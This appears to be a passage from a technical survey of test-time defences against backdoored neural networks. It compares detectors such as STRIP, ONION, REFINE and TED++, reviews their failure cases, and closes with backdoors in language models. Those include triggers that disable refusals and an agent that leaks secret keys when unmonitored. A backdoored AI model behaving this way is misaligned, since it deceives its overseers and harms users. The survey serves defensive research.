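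The added delay was 6 to 30 milliseconds, well within the limit for a car. Doan and colleagues reported that SentiNet took 23.3 seconds on the same task, far longer than its designers had estimated.

An attacker who controls training can try to keep the trigger out of the heatmap. Doan and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty for heatmap activity on triggered images. A weak penalty had little effect on Februus, while a strong one lowered both the model's accuracy and the attack success rate. With the strong penalty, the model's average confidence also fell below 20%, which a customer would notice.

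Like SentiNet, Februus can't cut out a warp or a faint overlay. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that make an object disappear from an object detector's output. A method that looks for the region behind a prediction can't work if the model predicts nothing.

### Deleting suspicious words

The equivalent for text is to delete the trigger word. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, look for words that make a sentence less natural, using the language model GPT-2. GPT-2 gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it, and the perplexity of a text with $n$ words is

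$$p_0 = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. ONION removes one word at a time, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of what remains, and gives the word the suspicion score

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier.

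In one film review from the experiments, the attacker inserted the nonsense word "tq": "Jagger the actor is someone you want to tq see again." Removing "tq" lowers the perplexity by 211.49, and removing "Jagger" lowers it by 85.85. ONION deletes both, leaving "the actor is someone you want to see again", which loses the name but still expresses the same opinion.

A higher threshold would have kept "Jagger" in the text, but no threshold avoids all such mistakes. In another review, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88, while the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review, so any threshold low enough to remove "mb" would also remove "soccer". The defender can tune the threshold on clean texts or set it to zero.

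Qi and colleagues tested five attacks on film reviews, tweets and news articles. On average, ONION lowered the attack success rate by 56 percentage points and clean accuracy by about one point, but many attacks still succeeded. In their analysis of one model, ONION deleted the trigger word from 690 of 912 poisoned reviews. The attack succeeded on all 222 of the others and on 18% of the 690, which is 38% of all the poisoned reviews. Some of that 18% must be ordinary mistakes, because the model also misclassifies about 9% of clean reviews.

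Deleting harmless words did little damage to the same model's accuracy. ONION altered 524 of 1,821 clean reviews, and the model classified only about 82% of these correctly. But overall accuracy fell by just 0.9 points, or about 16 reviews, so most of the altered reviews that the model got wrong must have been difficult before any words were deleted.

ONION works much less well when the trigger is a whole sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie". About 76% of these attacks still succeeded on the same kind of model. Each word in the sentence fits its neighbours, so removing one probably doesn't make the text much more natural. Qi and colleagues also say ONION is unlikely to stop triggers that consist of a grammatical structure or a choice of synonyms, because these add no extra words. The method is also fairly slow, because it runs GPT-2 once on the full text and once for each word it tries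 removing.

### Rebuilding the whole image

Defenders who can't locate the trigger can degrade the entire image and restore it with a model trained on ordinary images. BDMAE (2023) hides parts of the image and reconstructs them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches. Zero-shot image purification, or ZIP (2023), restores the degraded image with a diffusion model. Neither method requires knowledge of the trigger, but both must degrade the image enough that the restoration doesn't reproduce the trigger.

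A simplified calculation shows how much that is. Suppose the defence adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and the restorer has to decide whether a certain mark was in the original picture. Let $c$ be the size of the mark, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes it makes to the pixel values. If the mark was there, the noisy picture typically favours that explanation by a factor of $e^{c^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. But the restorer has also learned that pictures without the mark are, say, $R$ times as common as pictures with it. It therefore tends to leave the mark out when $R$ is larger than that factor, or

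$$\sigma > \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\ln R}}.$$

For example, a patch of 3 by 3 pixels that changes each of its 27 colour values by 0.5 has a size of 2.6. If pictures without such a patch are a million times as common as pictures with one, the noise has to exceed 0.49 to remove it, which is about half the range from black to white. A genuine detail of the same size that is a hundred times as common as the patch survives noise up to 0.61, so noise between these levels removes the patch and keeps the detail. However, a genuine detail that is as common as the first but half its size disappears at 0.30, so noise that removes the patch also removes this detail.

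The restorer removes the patch because the patch is unlikely in a natural image, whether or not it activates a backdoor. If a triggered image looks as natural as a clean one, $R$ is close to 1 and the restorer has no basis for changing it.

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with BDMAE, ZIP and ShrinkPad, which shrinks and pads the image. The table gives the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent. The rotation attack's trigger is a rotation of the image.

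| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 13.4 | 3.2 | 19.1 | 0.8 |
| Overlay | 100 | 5.9 | 84.8 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Warp | 100 | 34.8 | 99.9 | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| Physical trigger | 100 | 13.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 1.7 |
| Rotation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.9 | 1.2 |
| Clean-label | 96.0 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 90.1 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive patch | 97.2 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 78.5 | 0.8 |
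| *Average clean accuracy* | 91.9 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 | 90.5 |

BDMAE did well against the patch trigger but hardly affected the overlay or the warp. When a trigger covers the whole image, the visible parts also contain it, so the autoencoder probably reproduces it in the parts it fills in. ZIP removed the overlay and the warp but lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. Neither defence stopped the attack that uses rotation as its trigger, and a rotated picture still looks like a natural picture.

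Results also varied by dataset. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, the overlay attack still succeeded 93% of the time against ZIP, and BDMAE lowered average clean accuracy from 67.5% to 55.5%. These figures come from the designers of a competing method, who may not have tuned BDMAE and ZIP as carefully as their own.

Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of two of the defences by padding more in ShrinkPad and hiding more of the image in BDMAE. In both cases, the attack success rate and clean accuracy fell together.

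Estimating the trigger first can limit the damage, because the defender can then train a network to remove only that pattern. BTI-DBF, one of the methods Chen and colleagues tested, does this. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the patch attack's success rate to 5.6% with a clean accuracy of 89.1%, but 61.5% of overlay attacks and 88.9% of clean-label attacks still succeeded. Its estimate of the overlay pattern looked quite different from the real one. Chen and colleagues warn that such methods can also find "pseudo-triggers", patterns that fool the model but are not the attacker's trigger. A network trained to remove one of these may damage clean content and leave the real trigger in place.

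### Shuffling the labels

Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the model's labels staying the same. The model must still classify a stop sign as a stop sign after the transformation, so the transformation has to preserve the features of stop signs. A defender who can't distinguish these features from the trigger's will preserve some of the trigger too.

REFINE therefore changes what the labels mean. The defender shuffles the classes so that each one moves. For example, the model's answer "yield" might now stand for "stop". A trainable network, a U-Net, then learns to turn pictures of stop signs into pictures that the model labels "yield". These don't have to look like either sign to a person. The final answer is

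$$y = M(F(T(x))),$$

where $T$ is the U-Net, $F$ the unchanged model and $M$ the shuffle.

Training requires clean, unlabelled images from the same distribution as the original training data. The original model labels them, and the U-Net learns to reproduce these labels after the shuffle. A second term in its training objective makes the transformed images more similar within a class and less similar between classes.

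To support the argument about fixed labels, Chen and colleagues offer a theorem. Let $\tilde x$ be the transformed version of $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ be the distributions of the model's representations before and after the transformation. The theorem states that, for $K$ classes,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x)-F(\tilde x)\rVert_2 \le 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\;W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu).$$

The left side is the average change in the model's answers. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to produce the other. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how closely $\tilde x$ depends on $x$. Chen and colleagues conclude that a defence that hardly moves the representations can't change the answers to triggered inputs.

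The theorem is false as stated. A transformation that swaps two equally common pictures, a cat and a dog, is a counterexample. It leaves the distribution of representations unchanged, so the right side is zero, but it changes both answers. REFINE's shuffle is a swap of this kind. If all classes are equally common, it can change every answer while hardly changing the overall distribution.

A transformation can't change the model's answer to an input much unless it moves that input's representation. A defence must therefore move the representations of triggered inputs, but it doesn't follow that it must also move those of clean inputs. Februus nearly eliminated patch attacks while lowering clean accuracy by less than two points, without changing any labels. The trade-off between removing triggers and preserving clean accuracy therefore seems to come mainly from not knowing where the trigger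 is.

When Chen and colleagues trained REFINE without the shuffle on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed within one point of the undefended model's, but the attack success rate remained between 63% and 99.5% for six of the seven attacks. With the shuffle, it was at most 2%. The shuffle therefore matters, but this doesn't prove that fixed labels force a trade-off. The shuffle makes copying the input a bad solution. Without it, a U-Net that just copies its input reproduces the original model's answers exactly, so most of the training objective doesn't penalise it for leaving the trigger in.

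The shuffle also makes the attack success rate misleading. Suppose the sticker survives the transformation and still makes the model output "speed limit", which after the shuffle might stand for "no entry". The attack counts as a failure because the image didn't get the attacker's label, even though the backdoor worked and the car still misclassifies the sign. The attack success rate against REFINE could therefore be near zero even if it removed no triggers. The main results include only clean accuracy and attack success rate. They show that an attacker can no longer choose the label, which is valuable, but only accuracy on triggered images would show whether the model classifies those images correctly.

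The same problem affects the test against an adaptive attacker. Chen and colleagues trained a backdoored model to keep its backdoor working through a simulated version of REFINE. Against the real defence, the attack success rate was about 1% on both datasets. The attacker doesn't know which of about 1.3 million possible shuffles the defender will use for ten classes. The attacker's training also lowered the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5% before any defence, so a customer might reject the model.

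REFINE preserves clean accuracy well, though not quite as well as Chen and colleagues report. They write that it improves accuracy on the ImageNet subset, but in their table accuracy falls for four of the seven models, and the average falls from 67.5% to 66.5%.

### Repairing the model with the triggers it receives

All these defences have to process every query because the backdoor stays in the model. In *Backdoor Defense via Test-Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He use triggered inputs that arrive during operation to find and remove the neurons responsible for the backdoor. In their main experiments, the defender has a batch of 100 unlabelled images, ten of which carry the trigger.

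The defender must first find some of the triggered images. For each image in the batch, the method temporarily switches off the neurons that respond most strongly to it, along with some that contribute little to the model's predictions. It then counts how many predictions change across the batch. If the image is clean, mainly the predictions for clean images change, but if it carries a trigger, these neurons probably include the backdoor's, so the predictions for the other triggered images change as well. The method selects the six images that cause the most changes.

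It then estimates how much each neuron contributes to the attack. Testing one neuron at a time can fail. Suppose two neurons can each activate the backdoor alone. Switching off either of them changes nothing, so both appear harmless. Guan and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. For neuron $i$ it is

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\right],$$

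where $\pi$ is a random order of the neurons, $S_\pi^i$ is the set of neurons that come after $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the attack success rate when only the neurons in the given set are active. In the example, whichever neuron comes last in the order gets the full credit of 100%. Each comes last half the time, so each has a Shapley value of 50%.

Large networks have too many possible orders to evaluate, so the method averages over about 40 random ones. It also computes how much each neuron contributes to accuracy, using the model's own predictions as labels. It then permanently removes neurons that matter for the attack but not for accuracy.

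On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, this lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 88.2% to 2.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate of six attacks fell from 99.0% to 2.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.1%. When neurons were chosen by how strongly they respond to the selected images instead of by Shapley value, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 16.4%.

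The repair depends on selecting the right images. When Guan and colleagues used TeCo to select them for a VGG network, its detection was no better than chance, and 65.6% of attacks still succeeded after the repair, compared with 2.6% when they used their own detector. When they picked images at random for the ResNet, 65.2% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell by 8.6 points, so repairing a model with the wrong images can be worse than not repairing it.

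That is a concern if triggers are rare. Guan and colleagues tested a case where 1% of images carried a trigger and some batches had none. Pooling 20 batches and combining their detector with TeCo reduced the attack success rate to 5.7% but lowered clean accuracy by almost eight points. In a service with ten triggered queries among 100,000, triggers would be a hundred times rarer, and a typical batch would contain none. The defender would need another reason to suspect an attack before starting the repair.

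A defender with enough clean data can repair the model before an attack occurs. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* adds the shift it computes for the target class to the representations of clean images, then retrains the model to give these images their original labels. This method requires clean images and an accurate estimate of the shift, but no real triggered inputs. Both kinds of repair require control of the model, but they add no computation when the repaired model answers queries.

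## Under what conditions do these defences fail?

Every test-time defence assumes that the trigger has a certain property, so a trigger without that property can evade it, as warping triggers evade STRIP. A defence can also fail against a trigger it normally catches, for example when the defender's clean images don't resemble the real queries or when attacks are extremely rare.

### Ten triggers and two detectors

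Xian and colleagues tested STRIP and their own distance score against ten attacks. The score measures how far a query's latent representation lies from the average clean one. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trigger | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Distance score, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, GTSRB | Distance score, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Patch tailored to the network (TrojanNN) | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
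| Overlay (Blended) | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Faint pattern, clean-label (SIG) | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Invisible, sample-specific (SSBA) | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Input-aware | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Source-specific (TaCT) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

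STRIP and the distance score both detect an ordinary patch trigger. Against the other nine triggers on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC ranges from 0.39 to 0.84, while the distance score's is at least 0.92.

STRIP's AUROC of 0.39 against warps is below 0.5, which means it tends to rate warped images as less suspicious than clean ones. Some of its earlier results were inverted in the same way. If the scores for clean and warped images followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images would flag only about 0.3% of warped ones.

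Xian and colleagues claim improvements in AUROC of up to 300% over STRIP, but the largest gain over STRIP in their table is 164%, from 0.33 to 0.87 against Adaptive-Patch on GTSRB. Their score does beat two simpler distance rules by about 350% in one case, from 0.22 to 0.99. But such percentages mean little when the baseline is below 0.5, since reversing STRIP's score would have raised its AUROC from 0.33 to 0.67.

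### A second set of tests

*TED++* compared five detectors on nine attacks. SCALE-UP brightens the query, and IBD-PSC amplifies the model's weights. TED and its successor, TED++, follow the query from layer to layer, and both had five clean images per class. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 first, then for GTSRB.

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | *TED++* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
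| Patch | 0.64 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| Tailored patch | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.63 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Overlay | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 1.00 |
| Input-aware | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Warp | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.30 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
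| Source-specific (TaCT) | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 0.49 | 0.69 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
| Source- and sample-specific | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.82 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.60 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.97 |

Both studies found that STRIP fails against warps and does poorly against TaCT, but they disagree about other attacks. Against Adaptive-Patch on GTSRB, STRIP scored 0.33 in one study and 0.99 in the other. The largest gain over STRIP that Xian and colleagues report would disappear if the other study's result were used. Against an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the scores were 1.00 and 0.64, respectively. Both studies used ResNet-18, so the type of network doesn't explain these differences.

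The results for TED and *TED++* are also imprecise. Their CIFAR-10 scores are all multiples of 1/2,500, which suggests that each test used only 50 clean and 50 triggered images. At that sample size, an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.05. Against TaCT on CIFAR-10, TED scored 0.74, 0.75, 0.69 and 0.89 with 20, 10, 5 and 2 clean images per class. Fewer clean images should not help, so the rise to 0.89 is probably noise.

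### Faint triggers and triggers that cover the whole image

STRIP and SCALE-UP may miss a faint overlay because they rely on the trigger still working after the image is altered. Blending the image evenly with a clean one, for example, reduces a 10% overlay to 5%. Against overlays on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC was 0.61 in one study and 0.74 in the other, and SCALE-UP's was 0.69. Yet STRIP easily detected a faint Hello Kitty overlay in tests by Gao and colleagues. The results may differ because the overlays differed in strength.

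Detectors that do not alter the image do better. The distance score reached 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on GTSRB, and IBD-PSC reached 1.00 and 0.91 respectively.

IBD-PSC would have missed most of the overlays on GTSRB at the threshold used in the test, where its F1 score was only 0.36. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of triggered inputs caught, and 1 is perfect. If half the test images carried a trigger, an F1 score of 0.36 means the detector caught between 22% and 44% of them. Against Adaptive-Blend on GTSRB, the F1 score was 0.09 despite an AUROC of 0.86. The detector ranked the images fairly well in both cases, but the threshold was poorly set.

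### Triggers that work only on some classes

TaCT's trigger is source-specific, so the backdoor activates only if the network recognises both the source class and the trigger. When STRIP blends a triggered stop sign with an image of something else, it weakens the evidence of a stop sign, and the backdoor may not activate. IBD-PSC does not alter the image, but its AUROC still fell to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on GTSRB.

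The distance score's AUROC of 0.71 on GTSRB is too low for practical use. Under the same normal-distribution assumption as before, the score would detect about 6% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%.

Triggers that also vary from image to image are even harder to detect. STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC all scored between 0.49 and 0.53 against them, about the same as random guessing. On Tiny ImageNet, IBD-PSC fell to 0.34.

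Detectors that follow an input through the layers work better, since the early layers still place a triggered stop sign among other stop signs. *TED++* reached an AUROC of at least 0.92 against both source-specific attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its AUROC dropped to 0.79, which corresponds to catching about 12% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. The problem therefore remains open for larger sets of classes.

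### Triggers that change with the input

Each of Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers works only on the image it was made for, so the attack defeats any detector that, like SentiNet, copies a suspicious region onto other images. Nguyen and Tran also found no visible trace of the trigger in Grad-CAM heatmaps, which SentiNet and Februus use to locate it. Smoothing the image or reducing its colours did not stop the attack either.

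They report that the attack also bypasses STRIP, and Abbasi and colleagues list input-aware triggers among those that can get around test-time defences. In later tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP's AUROC against this attack was 0.28 for Liu and colleagues, 0.84 for Xian and colleagues and 0.99 in *TED++*. The definition of the attack may explain some of this variation. STRIP's blends contain both the image that the trigger belongs to and one that it doesn't. The attacker's training doesn't determine how the network should treat such a mixture, so two networks with the same attack could behave differently.

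The evidence is more consistent for warps, which also change different pixels in different pictures. Four separate studies measured an AUROC between 0.39 and 0.48 for STRIP on CIFAR-10. SCALE-UP's results vary more, since its designers measured 0.92 on CIFAR-10, but *TED++* reports 0.72 there and 0.30 on GTSRB. The distance score, IBD-PSC, TED and TED++ all scored at least 0.89 on both datasets, so warps are mainly a problem for detectors that disturb the image.

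### Triggered inputs that look clean inside the network

The attacks Adaptive-Patch, Adaptive-Blend and LIRA make triggered inputs resemble clean ones in the layers that activation-based detectors examine. The trigger still has to change the predicted label, so some difference must appear by the final layer, but it can be small in earlier layers.

TED is affected most. Its AUROC against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 was 0.62 with five clean images per class and 0.76 with 20. *TED-LaST* attributes this to TED weighting all layers equally, which can hide a subtle shift in a few informative layers. Its method gives more weight to the layers that best separate the classes and makes more use of class labels. The paper reports precision (the share of alarms that are real) above 90% and an F1 score above 85% against every adaptive attack tested. With those scores, the method could still miss up to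 about a quarter of the triggered inputs.

The distance score worked well against Adaptive-Blend, with an AUROC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on GTSRB. Xian and colleagues then tried attacks that shrink the distance between clean and triggered representations. On GTSRB, the AUROC was 0.86 against LIRA and 0.82 against their own attack, which targets the distance their detector uses. A detector with an AUROC of 0.82 would catch about 15% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%, again assuming normal distributions. An attacker who knows the score therefore has a considerable advantage.

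*TED++* argues that no attack has yet made triggered inputs perfectly inseparable from clean ones, and cites its success against Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend. But both attacks were public before the detector was, so they can't have been designed to evade it.

Concealment can make an attack less reliable, though the loss is sometimes small. In the same tests, Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend succeeded about 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 100% for an ordinary patch, but more than 99% of the time on GTSRB.

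*SpecGuard* (2026) measured the trade-off between hiding a backdoor and keeping it effective in language models. Its detector tracks how often a large model accepts the words that a small draft model proposes. An attacker who penalised this signal lightly during training kept a fully effective backdoor, but the detector's AUROC was still 0.92. Stronger penalties pushed detection towards chance, but the attack success rate fell to 23%, then 6% and finally zero. Another attacker might find a way to hide the signal that weakens the backdoor less.

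### Sound, screens and objects

Brightening or blurring an image has no exact equivalent for other kinds of data. *STEP* (2026) tested several detectors on a network that identifies speakers by voice. STRIP had AUROCs of 0.9997 against a sine tone and 1.00 against a natural background sound. SCALE-UP, which multiplied the amplitude of the sound wave instead of the pixel values, had an AUROC of 0.50 against all seven attacks. One likely reason is that many speech systems adjust every recording to a standard volume, which undoes the multiplication.

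TeCo, which looks for uneven robustness to different kinds of corruption, tended to score clean inputs as more suspicious than triggered ones in six of the seven attacks. Its AUROC was between 0.05 and 0.21 against those six and 0.85 against the seventh. *STEP* attributes the inversion to the corruptions, which damage ordinary speech more than they damage the triggers. Reversing the score would make TeCo work against the six attacks but fail against the seventh.

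On agents that operate a computer screen, STRIP again did well only against a patch, the trigger most like its original test case. *IDEA* found that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, STRIP caught 93.7% of triggered steps when the trigger was a patch and at most 16.9% with other triggers. A separate vision-language model that judged the screens caught 48.1% of pop-up triggers but at most 2.8% of the others.

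Object detection, where a network draws boxes around the things it recognises, also needed its own method. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduced a detector called TRACE, which had an average AUROC of 0.897 across 42 backdoored models and outperformed STRIP, TeCo, SCALE-UP and FreqDetector. Ordinary objects can mislead a test based on context. In one of the paper's examples, the network recognised a banana largely from the green plants around it, so changing the background affected a harmless detection.

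### Clean images that don't represent the queries

TED deteriorates quickly when it has fewer clean images. Its average AUROC on GTSRB fell from 0.95 with 20 images per class to 0.65 with two, while *TED++*'s fell from 0.98 to 0.88.

The defender may also have no images for some classes. If the network predicts one of these classes, *TED++* substitutes the most probable class for which the defender has images. With 40% of the classes missing, its average AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.96 to 0.87 on GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet, the paper reports a rise from 0.81 to 0.88, but its main results give an average of 0.89 with no classes missing, so the AUROC probably fell slightly there too.

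Very unequal class sizes can make a detector unusable. *RPP* tested SCALE-UP on versions of MNIST in which the attacker's target class was larger than the other nine. The task was to clean training data, but the detector scored each image as it would score a query.

| Largest class compared with each other class | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 98.9% | 17.5% |
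| 10 times | 100% | 56.8% |
| 100 times | 100% | 84.3% |
| 200 times | 0.1% | 0.2% |

*RPP* attributes the failure to the detector's reliance on statistics that the largest class dominates. The largest class makes up 18%, 53% and 92% of the images in the first three rows, close to the share of clean images that SCALE-UP flagged. A more specific explanation is that SCALE-UP was probably flagging nearly every clean image of the target class, since brightening a digit from that class leaves its label unchanged. This doesn't explain the last row, where the detector flagged almost nothing.

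Queries can also change after the defender sets up the detector, and the guarantee on false alarms then no longer holds. In the earlier example of a 512-dimensional representation, the threshold flags 1% of clean inputs. If a new camera shifts every clean representation by a length of 5, the false positive rate rises to about 6%. With a shift of 10, it exceeds 70%. The defender can't tell such a shift from a trigger of the same size using the distance score. The defender could reset the detector with clean images from the new camera, but someone would have to collect and check them.

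Even without drift, a low average false positive rate can hide a high rate on a minority of inputs. Suppose 5% of a car's clean pictures show signs at night and the rest show them in daylight. If the detector rejects 16% of the night pictures and 0.2% of the daytime ones, its overall false positive rate is about 1%, which meets the target.

### Clean images that contain the trigger

An attacker who gets triggered images into the validation set can raise the threshold. With 1,000 validation images and a limit of 1%, the exact method of Tong and colleagues uses the fifth-highest score as the threshold. Suppose 20 of those images carry the trigger, and the detector scores every triggered image higher than every clean one. The 20 highest scores then belong to triggered images, and the threshold is the fifth-highest of them. A new triggered image is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to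 21st among the triggered images, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five. The detector therefore catches 5/21 of the attacks, or 24%, instead of all of them.

The bad images also affect the score itself. Say clean inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction and the trigger shifts an input by 10. If triggered images make up 2% of the set, they raise the measured variance in the trigger's direction to about 3, and the trigger's contribution to the squared distance falls from 100 to about 32. Beatrix's medians limit this effect, but they don't protect a threshold that depends on the few highest scores.

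### When almost every query is clean

Suppose one query in 10,000 carries a trigger, as in the earlier example of a service with 100,000 queries a day. A detector that catches 99% of triggered inputs and has a 5% false positive rate then raises about 500 false alarms for each real one, so any given alarm has about a 0.2% chance of being an attack.

Tests with equal numbers of clean and triggered images don't show how poorly a detector can perform when triggered images are rare. On CIFAR-10, *TED++* had an F1 score of 0.971 against Adaptive-Patch. With 50 images of each kind, this corresponds to catching all 50 triggered images and flagging three clean ones. If only one query in 10,000 carried the trigger, the same detector would have an F1 score of 0.003.

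For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.01%. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence requires about 30,000 clean inputs, even with the most efficient method. A second detector could check the first one's alarms. If it also had a 5% false positive rate and its errors were independent of the first's, only 25 false alarms would remain per 10,000 queries. But detectors tend to react to the same unusual images, so the real reduction would probably be smaller.

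Most models presumably have no backdoor, and any alarm on such a model is false. Pichler and colleagues complain that researchers test almost all defences only on backdoored models and don't report false positive rates on clean ones. This omission matters most for detectors with a fixed threshold, such as TeCo, for which Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 1. Defenders can control false alarms, whether or not a model has a backdoor, by setting the threshold with clean inputs to that model.

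The number of alarms is weak evidence of whether a backdoor exists. Over 10,000 queries, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% raises 500 alarms on average for a clean model and 501 for a backdoored one. Chance alone typically changes the total by about 22.

### When the model has been compressed

Many services quantise a model before using it, which means compressing it by storing its weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defences on quantised models with an ordinary patch as the trigger. They report that 8-bit quantisation reduced the detection rate from 20% to 0%, while the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

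The 20% is two successes in ten runs, with each of the five defences run once on CIFAR-10 and once on GTSRB. Both successes came from Neural Cleanse, which scans the model for a trigger before use. The other four defences failed even without compression. If compression had no effect, two successes placed at random among the 20 compressed and uncompressed runs would both fall among the uncompressed ones 24% of the time.

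STRIP was the only test-time defence in the study, which could hardly have shown whether it works. According to the protocol, each defence received only the model and clean images, so STRIP had no triggered queries to detect. A model was flagged if more than 5% of held-out images had an entropy below the 5th percentile for clean images. By definition, about 5% of clean images fall below that percentile, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

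The result for Neural Cleanse may also be a technical artefact. On the uncompressed CIFAR-10 model, the smallest patch it found for the target class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across classes. After 8-bit compression, the size was 27.9 for all ten classes. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights distorts the search for a patch, but the search seems to have stopped working altogether, since it gave the same size for every class. The PyTorch function they used compresses linear and recurrent layers by default, but not convolutional layers, and ResNet-18 has only one linear layer. Most of the network was therefore probably never compressed, which would explain why its accuracy did not change.

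Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the GTSRB model with 4-bit weights, but not in the equivalent CIFAR-10 model. However, the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%, and few customers would have accepted a model that inaccurate.

Compression could make test-time detectors less reliable, because rounding changes the probabilities and activations they measure. A threshold set on the original model may no longer give the intended false positive rate, so the defender should recalibrate it by running clean inputs through the compressed model. Pandey and Ye recommend running defences before compression, which is possible for a scanner but not for a detector that monitors the compressed model's answers. They also cite attacks in which the backdoor stays dormant until the model is compressed, and a scan of the original model could miss these.

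## What changes for language models that write text?

Most detectors for classifiers check whether a query keeps its label when the defender disturbs the input or the model. A chatbot has no label to check, and it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so two answers to the same question can differ even if the model has no backdoor. The defender has to measure something else, such as the chance of a refusal or the model's confidence in each token.

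### Triggers and targets without a fixed form

The attacker may want the model to produce a fixed string, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious program, or to express a particular attitude. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested their defence, *CleanGen*, against one backdoor that steers the sentiment of answers and another that makes them favour a particular brand.

The target can even be a general behaviour. In backdoor unalignment, which Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study in *Probe before You Talk*, the trigger switches off the model's refusals, so the model follows any harmful request that accompanies the trigger. The output depends on the request, so the same trigger can produce outputs with no sentence in common. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent (a language model that acts through software tools)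 that exposes secret access keys when it detects that nobody is monitoring its work.

Triggers also take more forms now. The same survey lists biblical style, grammatical templates, future events, and triggers spread over several turns of a conversation. ONION deletes words that don't fit a text, so it can't remove a style or a grammatical template and may delete harmless words instead.

If the trigger is a topic, ordinary users activate the backdoor without knowing it. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that produces manipulative text whenever somebody mentions Donald Trump. The user is then the victim, and rejecting the query would leave an innocent question unanswered. A warning or a corrected answer would be more useful.

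Many users access a language model only through a service. The service may return only text, though some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

### Joining the query to a request the model refuses

BEAT, the detector of Yi and colleagues, needs only text. It doesn't look for harmful answers, which can take any form, but for the disappearance of refusals, which look much alike:

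1. The defender collects some harmful requests, such as one for a program that breaks into a government database, and samples ten answers to each. The request with the most uniform answers, normally all refusals, becomes the probe $p$.
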